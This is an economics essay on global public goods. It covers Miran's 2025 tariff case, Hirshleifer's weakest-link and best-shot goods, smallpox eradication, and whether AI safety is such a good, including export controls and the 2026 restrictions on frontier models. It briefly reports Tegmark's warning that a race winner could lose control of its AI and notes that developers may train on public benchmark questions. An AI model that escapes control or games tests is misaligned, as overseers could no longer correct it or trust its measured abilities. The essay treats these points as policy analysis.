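In April 2025, Stephen Miran, then chairman of Trump's Council of Economic Advisers, argued that other countries should pay for the "global public goods" that the United States supplies (Miran, 2025, *CEA Chairman Steve Miran Hudson Institute Event Remarks*). He named two: American military protection, and the dollars and Treasury securities that the world uses for trade and saving. He said that foreign demand for dollars had made American goods too expensive abroad and helped to shrink the manufacturing workforce by more than a third from its peak.

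Miran suggested five ways for other countries to contribute. They could accept American tariffs without retaliating, open their own markets, spend more on defence and American weapons, build factories in the United States, or "simply write checks to Treasury".

Miran used the language of collective goods, but both of his examples, American defense and the dollar, are partly excludable. The United States can charge for them because it can refuse to defend an ally or freeze a government's dollars, as it did with the Russian central bank's in 2022. Foreigners who hold Treasury securities already pay by accepting a lower return. Miran acknowledged that foreign demand for these securities keeps American borrowing costs low, but he gave more weight to the damage it does to manufacturing.

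His first request would be worth a lot to a large country. In the bicycle example, the importing country gains $150 million from its tariff if its partner does not retaliate but loses $100 million if an equally large partner does.

Zhao Xijun, an economist at Renmin University in Beijing, told the South China Morning Post that paying the US Treasury directly would be like "collecting protection money on the streets". The comparison is fair when the United States offers relief from a danger it has created, such as its own tariffs, but less so when the danger is a Russian attack on a NATO member.

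### Who paid for the tariffs of 2025?

Miran expected foreigners to bear much of the cost of American tariffs. He argued that countries with large trade surpluses cannot easily find other customers, whereas Americans can buy elsewhere or make things at home. This amounts to arguing that ε is low in the optimal tariff formula.

Trump imposed tariffs on most of the world in April 2025, and the early evidence went against Miran. *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that American firms and households bore about 90 per cent of the burden of the 2025 tariffs. The bank later estimated that the tariffs had added 2.9 percentage points to goods inflation by February 2026.

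Suppose the foreign bicycle makers had absorbed only a tenth of the $20 duty instead of half. A bicycle would cost $108 in the shops, and imports would fall to 12 million. Buyers would lose $378 million and the treasury would collect $240 million, leaving the country $138 million worse off. The best tariff would then be only about 3 per cent. Foreign makers might absorb more of the duty once existing contracts ended, but with time they could also find other customers.

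These sums leave out what the United States gained by using tariffs as a threat. In 2025 the European Union and Japan accepted tariffs of 15 per cent on most of their exports without retaliating. Japan also promised $550 billion of investment in the United States, and South Korea promised $350 billion. These deals come close to what Miran had asked for. But if the investments earn a normal return for the investors, they are worth much less to the United States than a gift of the same size.

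China could threaten more in return. It retaliated with its own tariffs and restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for many magnets and electronic parts. The two governments agreed a truce in October 2025, which expires on 10 January 2027. Canada also retaliated, after the United States put a 50 per cent tariff on about $20 billion of Canadian goods in the summer of 2026. According to Almazora, the administration then eased the tariff for nine categories of goods before the November midterm elections. The administration may have been more worried about American voters than about Canada.

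### What the courts stopped, and what remains

American courts have restrained these tariffs more than the WTO has. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the president could not impose tariffs by declaring a national emergency (Popli, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Most of Trump's Tariffs Are Illegal*). Trump replaced the emergency tariffs with a temporary 10 per cent tariff under another law, and in May the Court of International Trade ruled that this also exceeded his authority.

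The government has had to repay much of the money it collected from the emergency tariffs. Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds*, reports that $166 billion was at stake and that importers had received more than $115 billion of it by August. A class action seeks automatic refunds for every importer who paid, a group of more than 330,000. The refunds go to American importers, including those that passed the cost on to their customers.

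Ikenberry's argument about domestic institutions has therefore held up better than his argument about international ones. But the courts objected only to the legal basis for the tariffs, and the administration has found another. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets it act against foreign practices it finds unreasonable and harmful to American commerce. On 24 July 2026 it began charging 10 to 12.5 per cent on goods from dozens of economies, according to Xinhua's *U.S. to impose new tariffs under Section 301 investigations* (2026). The stated reason was forced labour, but Seth (2026), in *Liberation Day 2.0?*, describes the duties as a replacement for Trump's original sweeping tariffs.

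On 25 November the Office of the US Trade Representative found that policies on manufacturing capacity in 14 economies were unreasonable and harmed American commerce (USTR 2026). It proposed a maximum tariff for each, and Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) lists the rates.

| Economy | Proposed maximum | If it concludes a trade agreement |
|---|---|---|
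| Vietnam | 35% | 20% |
| India | 25% | 17% |
| Singapore | 20% | 10% |
| China | 20% | – |
| Bangladesh, Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand | 18% | – |
| European Union, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan | 15% | – |

None of these tariffs was in effect on 3 December 2026. Anyone who wants to speak at the hearings has until 5 January 2027 to apply. The 15 per cent rates already reflect framework deals with the United States.

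The proposed tariffs would set a separate rate for each partner, with lower rates for Vietnam, India and Singapore if they reach an agreement, rather than follow the GATT's rule of equal treatment. This is what Conybeare meant by excludability.

The trade representative, Jamieson Greer, defends the proposal on the grounds that years of declarations at the G7, the G20 and the WTO did not stop governments from subsidising more factories than the world needs (China Money Network, *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners*, 2026). Gundermann, in *USTR's Overcapacity Findings* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026), argues that the tariffs will set back American efforts to reduce excess capacity. The tariffs would also fall on the European Union and Japan, whose cooperation the United States would need in any joint response to China.

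### A bill, a decline or a choice?

Miran explains American policy by saying that the United States is collecting for years of free riding. The grievance behind this is real, since the United States long spent a much larger share of its GDP on defence than its NATO allies did. Americans who lost factory jobs may also have gained little from the government's cheap borrowing.

But a charge for American protection and dollars should depend on how much each country uses them. The United States has promised to defend Japan and South Korea, but not Cambodia or Bangladesh, yet it proposes tariffs of 15 per cent on Japan and South Korea and 18 per cent on Cambodia and Bangladesh. For years Singapore bought more goods from the United States than it sold there, yet it faces 20 per cent unless it reaches an agreement. The rates instead follow trade deals and complaints about industrial policy. Americans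 also seem to have paid most of the tariffs themselves. Demands for more NATO spending fit Miran's explanation much better, because they fall on countries that the United States protects.

Others see a declining power that is less able to be generous. *Unilateral Trade Liberalization* cites the economists Jagdish Bhagwati and Douglas Irwin, who called this the "diminished giant syndrome". Britain's support for free trade weakened as its share of world trade fell, and American support followed the same pattern a century later. According to Carvalho and colleagues, the economists Aaditya Mattoo and Robert Staiger also link America's loss of hegemonic power to its move from rules to power-based bargaining.

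Olson's condition implies that the largest economy may stop supporting an open system as other economies grow, because its share of the benefit no longer covers the cost. But the timing fits this explanation only loosely. The American share of rich countries' output fell fastest before 1970, while the United States was still cutting tariffs. China's growth since 2000 fits the recent change better.

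American power has also declined unevenly. Basis Point Insight's *Prepare For The Global Euro* notes that the US share of world GDP has fallen from 35 per cent at the time of the Bretton Woods conference, while the dollar has remained dominant. A country in this situation has less to gain from paying for an open system but can still threaten to shut others out of its networks. It is therefore more tempted to exploit its position than a country that has declined generally or remained dominant.

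A change in preferences best explains the timing. The relative size of the American economy barely changed between 2024 and 2025, but the country's average tariff rose to its highest level since the 1930s after a new president took office. Basis Point Insight describes a hegemon that "refuses to supply global public goods", which implies that it could still supply them.

The change spans more than one president, however. Joe Biden kept most of the tariffs on China from Trump's first term, raised some of them and continued to block appointments to the WTO's appeals body. Both parties had become less willing to accept the old rules. Relative decline may explain much of that shared shift, but the broad tariffs on allies, which Biden did not impose, look more like Trump's choice.

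A later president could choose differently, but restoring the old system may be harder than abandoning it. In the model by Carvalho and colleagues, once power has replaced rules, only a true hegemon will take on the burden of establishing them, while a country that is merely the largest will not, even if rules it inherited would have lasted.

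## Which goods can one provider supply for everyone, and is AI safety among them?

Whether a dominant member can supply a collective good alone depends on how the members' efforts combine, as well as on its wealth and willingness to pay. Anna's embankment was a simple case because each metre protected the whole plain, no matter who paid for it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the supply of some other collective goods depends on the largest or smallest effort.

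### Three ways to combine the same efforts

If xᵢ is the effort of member i and X is the amount of the good that everyone enjoys, Hirshleifer's three rules are as follows:

- For a summation good, X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. A relief fund for flood victims works this way, because a euro helps equally whoever gives it.
- For a best-shot good, X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). Once one team can forecast floods accurately, less accurate forecasts add nothing.
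- For a weakest-link good, X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). If each landowner has to build a wall along their own stretch of river, the water comes in where the wall is lowest.

Suppose Anna's effort is 6, Ben's is 3 and Clara's is 1.

| | Summation | Best-shot | Weakest-link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original efforts (6, 3, 1) | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Anna adds 4 (10, 3, 1) | 14 | 10 | 1 |
| Ben adds 2 (6, 5, 1) | 12 | 6 | 1 |
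| Clara adds 2 (6, 3, 3) | 12 | 6 | 3 |

Some goods fall in between. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described goods for which every effort counts but the smallest count most. If the smallest effort has a weight of 1, the next a half and the largest a quarter, the original efforts of 1, 3 and 6 produce 1 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 4. Another unit from Clara, who contributes least, would add 1, while another from Anna, who contributes most, would add a quarter.

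Hirshleifer found that groups tend to undersupply weakest-link goods less than summation goods, even though any member can spoil a weakest-link good. Clara cannot shelter behind her neighbours' walls, because a low wall on her own stretch lets the river in. If the three owned equal farms and paid equal costs, each would want the height that was best for the group. Hirshleifer thought this might explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their part.

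He found that undersupply was worst for best-shot goods. Any effort short of the largest is wasted, so most members have no reason to contribute, and the provider supplies only as much as suits itself. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these predictions in experiments where players contributed in turn, and the results strongly confirmed them.

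A dominant member helps most with best-shot goods. If the good is worth more to that member than it costs, Olson's condition holds and nobody else has to contribute. A review of Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* gives the examples of satellite navigation and a missile system to deflect an asteroid. The review adds that governments would still prefer that another country pay, if one could. When only one country is capable of supplying the good, it can't wait for another to do so.

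A weakest-link good is different, because Anna could build a wall ten metres high along her own land and still be flooded from Clara's. Suppose a wall along each stretch costs 20, and stopping the flood is worth 60 to Anna, 25 to Ben and 15 to Clara. Clara would lose 5 by building, so she refuses, which makes the other two walls useless. If Anna pays Clara between 5 and 40, both will be better off. But then Ben has reason to claim that his wall isn't worth building either. Anna could also force Clara to build, which would leave Clara worse off than if nobody had built.

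### Why smallpox eradication needed every country

Edward Jenner, the English doctor who developed the smallpox vaccine, predicted in 1801 that it would annihilate the disease. The vaccine was close to a best-shot good, because doctors everywhere could use his discovery. Eradication took much longer, and the last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

Barrett shows in *Global Disease Eradication* why eradication is a weakest-link good. A disease dies out in a country once the immune share of the population reaches 1 − 1/R₀, where R₀ is the average number of people an infected person would infect if nobody were immune. For polio R₀ is about 6, so about five people in six must be immune. A disease disappears from the world only when the country with the lowest immunity reaches the required level. Until then it can return to countries that have eliminated it, as smallpox returned to Botswana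 from South Africa.

The United States had already stopped the spread of smallpox at home, but it went on vaccinating people in case a traveller brought the disease back. By one estimate, its precautions against smallpox cost about $150 million in 1968: $93 million for vaccination, $42 million in lost work, and most of the rest for checks on ships and travellers. It could safely end these precautions only when every other country was free of the disease.

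The smallpox eradication campaign that began in 1967 cost $298 million. International donors paid $98 million, and the countries where the disease persisted paid $200 million. The United States could have paid the entire bill and recovered the money within about two years. According to the Center for Global Development, the country saves the equivalent of all its contributions every 26 days.

By Olson's condition, then, the world was a privileged group many times over. But the United States could pay for vaccination in an Indian village only with Indian staff and the Indian government's permission. Most countries had good reason to cooperate. India, for example, spent about $17 million a year on its campaign and gained, by one of the lower estimates, $150 million a year.

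Other countries had less reason to eliminate smallpox. *Towards the endgame and beyond* gives the example of Ethiopia, where famine was a much bigger problem than the mild form of smallpox in circulation. Ethiopia was in Clara's position, and outsiders had to help pay. Barrett's model shows that the same problem can arise even among identical countries. The last country to eliminate a disease counts only its own benefit, although everyone gains when it completes the eradication. It also has less to fear from the disease by then, because its neighbours have stopped exporting infections.

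But donors were slow to pay. Barrett reports that the first budget for the intensified campaign passed by only two votes at the World Health Organization, and that for seven years all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. D. A. Henderson, who led the campaign, thought it had succeeded "by only the narrowest of margins".

The money was a summation good, so each rich country could hope that others would provide it. Governments also doubted that eradication was possible, since a malaria campaign costing more than $2 billion had just failed. But doubt alone does not justify giving so little. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, saving $150 million a year for ever is worth $5 billion, so even a one-in-ten chance of success would have been worth $500 million to the United States, more than the whole campaign cost.

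The savings were spread across American households, employers and clinics over many years, while the cost would have appeared at once in a government budget. Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance* argues that politicians may act against the global good to improve their chances of re-election, and that strong public opinion could do much of what a world government would do. The public put little pressure on politicians over smallpox. Theories that predict what a state will pay for from what the state as a whole would gain may therefore be wrong.

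Superpower rivalry may have helped the smallpox campaign more than public opinion did. The Soviet Union proposed eradication in 1958, and CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* explains that eradication served the interests of both superpowers. The Cold War at first kept them from working together, but later gave them a major reason to support the effort.

Paying the weakest link does not always work. By 2004, governments and charities had spent more than $3 billion over 16 years on eradicating polio. Leaders in the Nigerian state of Kano then refused to take part because they believed the vaccine was contaminated, an objection that a larger grant would have done little to answer. Polio spread to at least nine countries that had been free of it, and the World Health Organization had to persuade Kano's leaders to rejoin.

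### Sorting the parts of AI safety

AI safety covers measures to prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from AI systems, so it includes several goods that depend on effort in different ways. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) sorts these goods into the same three kinds, though the sorting below differs in places.

| Part of AI safety | Closest kind of good | What a leader can do alone |
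|---|---|---|
| Published safety methods and testing tools | Best-shot | Develop them and give them away |
| Incident monitoring | Summation | Report its own incidents |
| Not building or releasing a dangerous system | Weakest-link | Hold back, and pay or press others to do so |

Blomquist and colleagues cite advances in formal verification and robustness as examples of best-shot goods. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program behaves as intended, and robustness means that a system stays reliable when it receives unusual or hostile inputs. If one laboratory finds a good method and publishes it, others can use it without repeating the research. Laboratories can also share testing tools, though somebody has to keep the tools up to date.

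Monitoring is closer to a summation good because other developers can learn something new from each report of a failure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information. A leading developer sees many failures first, but it cannot report what happens inside other companies.

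Blomquist and colleagues class monitoring systems as a weakest-link good, since unsafe development in one unwatched country could endanger all the others. Monitoring is also partly additive, because each place's reports add to the total, but the places with the least monitoring matter most, as in Hirshleifer's intermediate cases.

Restraint comes closest to a weakest-link good if any one developer's system could do serious harm worldwide. It depends on fewer parties than smallpox eradication did, because few organisations can build the most capable systems. Unlike with the flood wall, a developer that holds back may lose customers to one that does not.

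### Free to read, costly to use

A published method is free to read, but using it may require extra computing power and specialists, which are scarce private goods. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer €10 million a year and prevents €50 million of expected harm, of which only €6 million would fall on the developer. The developer leaves it unused, even though someone else has already paid for the research. The leader has supplied the best-shot good, but protection still depends on each developer choosing to adopt it, much as ending smallpox depended on each country choosing to vaccinate.

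Research that makes a system safer can also make it more capable, a problem that Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". For example, better tools for understanding how a model works may help people both supervise it and build a more powerful one. Blomquist and colleagues think developers can fairly clearly separate capabilities from safety work such as monitoring tools, testing protocols, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms. Research on reliability and on making advanced systems do what people intend is harder to separate.

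This overlap resembles the joint products of a NATO army. A developer that expects safety research to improve its product has a private reason to pay for it, which should reduce undersupply. The developer also has a reason to keep the results secret, and a government may not want a rival state to have them. The overlap also makes it easier to present ordinary product improvement as safety work, a practice known as "safety-washing".

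Some AI safety needs no public-spirited provider because customers will buy it. A bank will pay more for a chatbot that does not reveal account details, and the benefit goes mostly to the bank and its customers. But the bank has little reason to pay for a safeguard that stops the same model from helping a stranger design a virus. Competition will therefore probably produce a good deal of the safety that protects users, but much less of the safety that protects everyone else.

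### How much time can a leader's restraint buy?

If the leader's system is much more dangerous than its rivals' systems, its restraint can protect everyone for a while. Suppose the leader's system has an 8 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and four rivals have weaker systems with a chance of half a per cent each. If the risks are independent, the total risk is about 10 per cent, and the leader can reduce it to about 2 per cent by holding back. Once all four rivals have systems as dangerous as the leader's, its restraint no longer makes much difference, because it reduces the total only from 34 per cent to 28 per cent.

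How soon this happens depends partly on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A developer cannot recall such a model or make users keep its safeguards. The research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

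The lag depends on the skill and on the test.

| What the estimate covers | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI, October 2025) | About 3 months |
| General capability (Epoch AI, May 2026) | 4 months |
| Cyber skills (Epoch AI, October 2026) | 6–7 months |
| Tests with public questions (separate analysis) | 4–6 months |
| Tests with private questions (separate analysis) | 8–10 months |

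The last two estimates come from *How far behind are open models?*, which compared results on 17 tests. Open models may do better on public tests because developers can train on the questions or on similar ones. If so, the true lag is longer than the public scores suggest, and a published safety test can lose some of its value once developers have prepared their models for it. Testing tools would then be a less perfect best-shot good than mathematical methods.

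A half-year lag between closed and open models in cyber skills gives defenders some time to fix their software before anyone can download an equally capable model, but today's open models can still do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

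The lag could grow if the leader stopped releasing models, because followers can train on a leading model's answers and would have less to copy. But other closed developers might take the lead long before any open-weight model did, so four months is closer to an upper limit on the delay one company could achieve by holding back than to a typical figure. If all the closed developers held back together, the open-weight lag would be the more relevant limit.

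The number of people who could ignore such restraint also grows over time. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best systems from a year or less before. Once a capability is available on such hardware, a leader that wanted to prevent its use would have to persuade individuals as well as laboratories.

### Does it help to call AI safety a global public good?

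Chinese and Western scientists met in Venice in September 2024 and issued a statement calling AI safety a global public good. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* begins its account of the meeting with the 1955 manifesto in which Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell asked scientists from East and West to warn of the danger of nuclear weapons. Later work has tried to make the idea of AI safety as a global public good more precise.

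Blomquist and colleagues think great powers may form a privileged group for some of these goods. For example, a state could write and enforce safety standards for its own benefit that also protect other countries. They add that states acting separately may push one another into a race, which would undo part of the benefit. The Singapore Consensus makes a narrower case for cooperation. It holds that some safety research gives its owner little competitive edge, so even rivals gain by sharing it. This argument applies well to best-shot goods that developers can separate from capabilities, but less well to restraint, which can make a developer lose its lead.

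*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) applies the idea of a public good to AI systems themselves and notes its agreement with the Venice statement. Making AI systems available to everyone can conflict with AI safety. A capable model that anyone may download is a collective good for people who want to use it, but if the model is also dangerous, releasing it makes everyone else's restraint ineffective.

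Blomquist and colleagues take seriously the criticism that a responsibility shared by the whole world can become nobody's. A few companies and states currently create most of the risk, and there are clear moral reasons to hold them to account. The criticism is strongest for restraint, because a general appeal to humanity could distract from the few developers who have to hold back. It is weaker for monitoring, which needs contributions from many countries.

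Critics of climate policy have complained that global agreements can unfairly impose uniform duties for a problem that rich countries mostly caused. Poorer countries may likewise see AI safety rules as a barrier to their development. The United Nations climate convention addressed the complaint about fairness with "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries have duties but not the same ones. The smallpox campaign is a more practical precedent, because the countries that gained most from eradication had reason to help pay for it abroad.

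The framing could also discourage private research. If everyone expects companies to give away their safety discoveries, some may leave the research to competitors. A government could avoid this by paying for the research itself, but it would then face the problem that kept donors from funding the smallpox campaign.

Researchers also disagree about what kind of problem restraint poses. Blomquist and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that invests in safety fears that a rival will use the opportunity to get ahead. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) suggests that it may instead be an assurance problem, in which each developer would hold back if it were confident that the others would too. Barrett draws the same distinction for diseases, where countries sometimes need only coordinate but at other times need an enforceable agreement.

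Which description fits depends on how much a developer fears the system it is building. A developer that expects a disaster to ruin it too may want only proof that its rivals have stopped. That proof is hard to get because software is difficult to verify. Inspectors could identify a smallpox case by the rash, but a developer can train a model without any outward sign of what it will be able to do.

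## Would a leading AI state pay for safety that protects others?

Under Olson's condition, a state will pay the full cost of a safety measure if its own share of the harm avoided is worth more than that cost. Suppose a measure costs 100 and prevents an expected worldwide loss of 1,000, a fifth of which would fall on the leading AI state. The measure is worth 200 to the leader, so it pays and gains 100 on net, while the rest of the world gets protection worth 800 without paying.

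Now suppose the measure also slows the leader's AI developers, and the leader values the advantage it loses over a rival at 150. The total cost is then 250 and the leader's benefit is only 200, so it does nothing. Other countries could pay the leader the missing 50 and still gain a great deal, but each would hope that another paid.

The leader's share of the loss depends on the kind of harm. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so a fifth is a reasonable guess for a financial disaster. But it has only about 4 per cent of the world's people. If a pandemic killed people everywhere at the same rate, and every life counted equally, the American share of the loss would be about 40. The measure would then be worth less than 100 to the United States, even if it had no rival.

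The leader's choice also depends heavily on what its government believes. An expected loss of 1,000 might mean a 1 per cent chance of losing 100,000. A president who thinks the chance is a tenth of that will value the measure at 20 instead of 200. In September 2026, Trump told reporters that people who warned about AI were "bringing up things that won't happen", and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Someone who holds both views will think a safety measure brings little benefit and gives up a large advantage.

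The rival faces a similar decision. Suppose each power can prevent a separate loss of 1,000 and would bear a fifth of both losses. If both act, neither gains an advantage over the other.

| Gain to leader, gain to rival | Rival acts | Rival does not act |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader acts** | 300, 300 | −50, 350 |
| **Leader does not act** | 350, −50 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one Bob and Sally faced over the radio station, so an agreement could help a great deal if each side could check that the other was keeping it. If the lost advantage were worth only 80, each power would do better to act whatever the other did.

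### The case for a secure lead

A state loses less by being careful when it is far ahead. Three months of extra testing may erase its lead if its rival is three months behind, but would make little difference if its rival is two years behind. In the example, a wider lead might reduce the lost advantage from 150 to 20, and the leader would then pay for safety. It would also have more to offer other countries in return for following its safety rules.

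In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, calls for a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. Members would coordinate their rules on testing AI models, help defend one another, and spread the economic benefits of AI, for example by approving new drugs jointly. They would also have to reject the use of AI for repression. The coalition would start with countries that already share these values and admit others as they met its standards, ideally until it included the whole world.

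The proposal uses excludable goods to get countries to contribute to a collective one, much as the trade unions Olson described used cheap insurance to attract members. Suppose the coalition's safety rules would cost a small country 30 and give it safety benefits worth only 5, so it would not adopt them for their own sake. If membership also gives it chip access worth 50, it joins and gains 25, and other countries become safer too.

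This works less well on China, the country whose cooperation matters most. China has its own AI companies and is building its own chip industry, so exclusion may slow it down without persuading it to follow the coalition's rules. Amodei answers that the coalition would still leave democracies best placed to contain and outcompete repressive states. That is a plan for winning a rivalry, and it provides safety for everyone only if the winner is careful. Amodei has a commercial interest in chip controls, which hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

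### Why a secure lead may invite domination

A lead in AI that makes it easier for a state to be cautious also makes it easier for that state to coerce others. Amodei compares a country with powerful AI facing one that is three years behind to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. Tariffs and sanctions have never given one state that kind of power over another.

The usual restraints on a hegemon would be weaker too. The victorious states Ikenberry describes, like the leader in the model by Carvalho and colleagues, had reason to follow rules because they might one day lose their lead. A government that believed AI would keep it ahead permanently would have little reason to bind itself in this way.

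Domestic checks could weaken as well. Amodei warns that AI may let a government get around democratic oversight, for example with automated drones that obey unlawful orders human soldiers might refuse. His coalition would require its members to have safeguards against this, but outsiders would have to trust those safeguards. A state that fears domination has reason to race, steal the leader's technology or sabotage it before the lead becomes secure.

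The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy, which he says some supporters privately call "hegemony", would harm even the United States. His main objection is that nobody knows how to control the systems such a race would produce, so the winner could lose control of its own AI. If he is right, a lead is useful only to a state that is willing to use the extra time to proceed cautiously.

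The hopeful and fearful accounts are compatible. A dominant state might pay to prevent an engineered pandemic because its own citizens would die in it, and still use its lead to dictate terms of trade. Olson's condition explains why the state would pay for prevention, but doesn't rule out its using its lead this way.

### The Baruch Plan

A leading state once offered to give up its monopoly on a dangerous technology. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mines to reactors, and have the right to inspect. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

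The plan grew out of a report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. Baruch added that violators should face swift punishment, and that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto it. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out controls. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping the veto. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

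The order of the steps was a serious obstacle because each side's plan left the other exposed during the transition. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up independent work on the bomb while the United States still had its arsenal. Even after destroying their bombs, the Americans would have known how to make more. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed first and trusted a closed society not to build bombs in secret.

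The American terms also made the authority look less neutral than it was meant to be. Most UN members were then friendlier to Washington than to Moscow, so the veto was the Soviet Union's main protection against being outvoted. In July 1946, during the talks, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

Stalin might have rejected better terms too, since he already had a bomb programme and probably wanted a bomb whatever Baruch offered. Historians still disagree about how sincere each government was. These doubts make the plan's failure weak evidence that a generous leader could have succeeded, but it is still good evidence that a leader's offer must leave its rival secure at every stage, including the first.

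An AI agreement would have a similar problem with the order of steps, and inspection would be harder. Software can be copied in minutes, while uranium mines and enrichment plants are difficult to hide. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, since only a few companies can make them.

### Chips and the export programme

The United States has used its control over chips mainly to stay ahead. Since October 2022, it has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that would have extended the controls to much of the world, with few limits for 18 allies and partners and caps for most other countries. The rule also covered the trained parameters, or weights, of some closed models, but it exempted models whose weights anyone could download, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out.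 The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the rule.

Chip controls could make the world safer by slowing the development of dangerous systems in China. But they don't limit equally dangerous American systems, and officials have been willing to relax them for fees that do nothing to make the chips safer. In August 2025, the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. That December, Trump said Nvidia could sell China a more powerful chip in return for 25 per cent.

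The government has since tried to close another route, moving in November 2026 to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips and servers, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints, because nobody can recall published weights. Hardware is an obvious candidate for such a chokepoint.

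The administration has preferred to sell American AI technology to friendly countries rather than withhold it. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, called for exporting American chips, models, software and standards as a package to countries willing to join an American "AI alliance". An executive order issued the same day set up a programme to promote these exports. *Understanding America's AI Action Plan, Part II* (Tree of Woe, 2026), a commentator's newsletter, describes the plan as ambitious and deregulatory.

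Like Amodei's coalition, this alliance would share technology with members and deny it to adversaries. But countries would qualify mainly by buying American products and cooperating with American export controls, rather than by adopting common safety rules. The plan does include some work that could protect everyone, such as research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and better screening of synthetic DNA orders.

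### Who may use the strongest models?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. The government then began to take over such decisions.

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order on the most capable models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom they and the government choose together. The order also created a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute fixes. Participation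 is voluntary, and the order rules out using this part to create a licensing requirement.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users. The Associated Press' *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) reports that the company said the directive did not specify the national security concerns. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the directive.

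Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the European Union was offered access to Mythos in early June and lost it within days. The ban also covered cyber defenders in friendly countries and foreign employees of American companies. On 26 June, the US government allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted American companies and agencies. It lifted the controls on both models four days later.

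OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models in late June at the government's request, and in early July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. By August, officials had reportedly finished the voluntary framework but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

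The critics are more convincing, because a company can hardly treat a request as optional when the government has just forced a competitor to withdraw its best products. Just Security argues that a mandatory system would have needed a basis in existing law or a new act of Congress, which may help explain why the administration kept the word "voluntary".

The episode shows that a leading state can impose restraint within hours when it sees a threat to itself. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) report in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that officials feared misuse by military intelligence in China, Russia or other hostile countries. That fear would explain why the order divided users by nationality. A rule meant to protect everyone would have divided them by what they might do with the models, since an American criminal could just as easily use them to attack a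 hospital abroad.

The same power could serve a president's private interests. The Center for American Progress gives the example of a government secretly giving one political party, but not the other, early access to a new model before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, but nobody outside the government can check how it chooses trusted partners while the rules are secret.

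### How much lead is Trump willing to risk?

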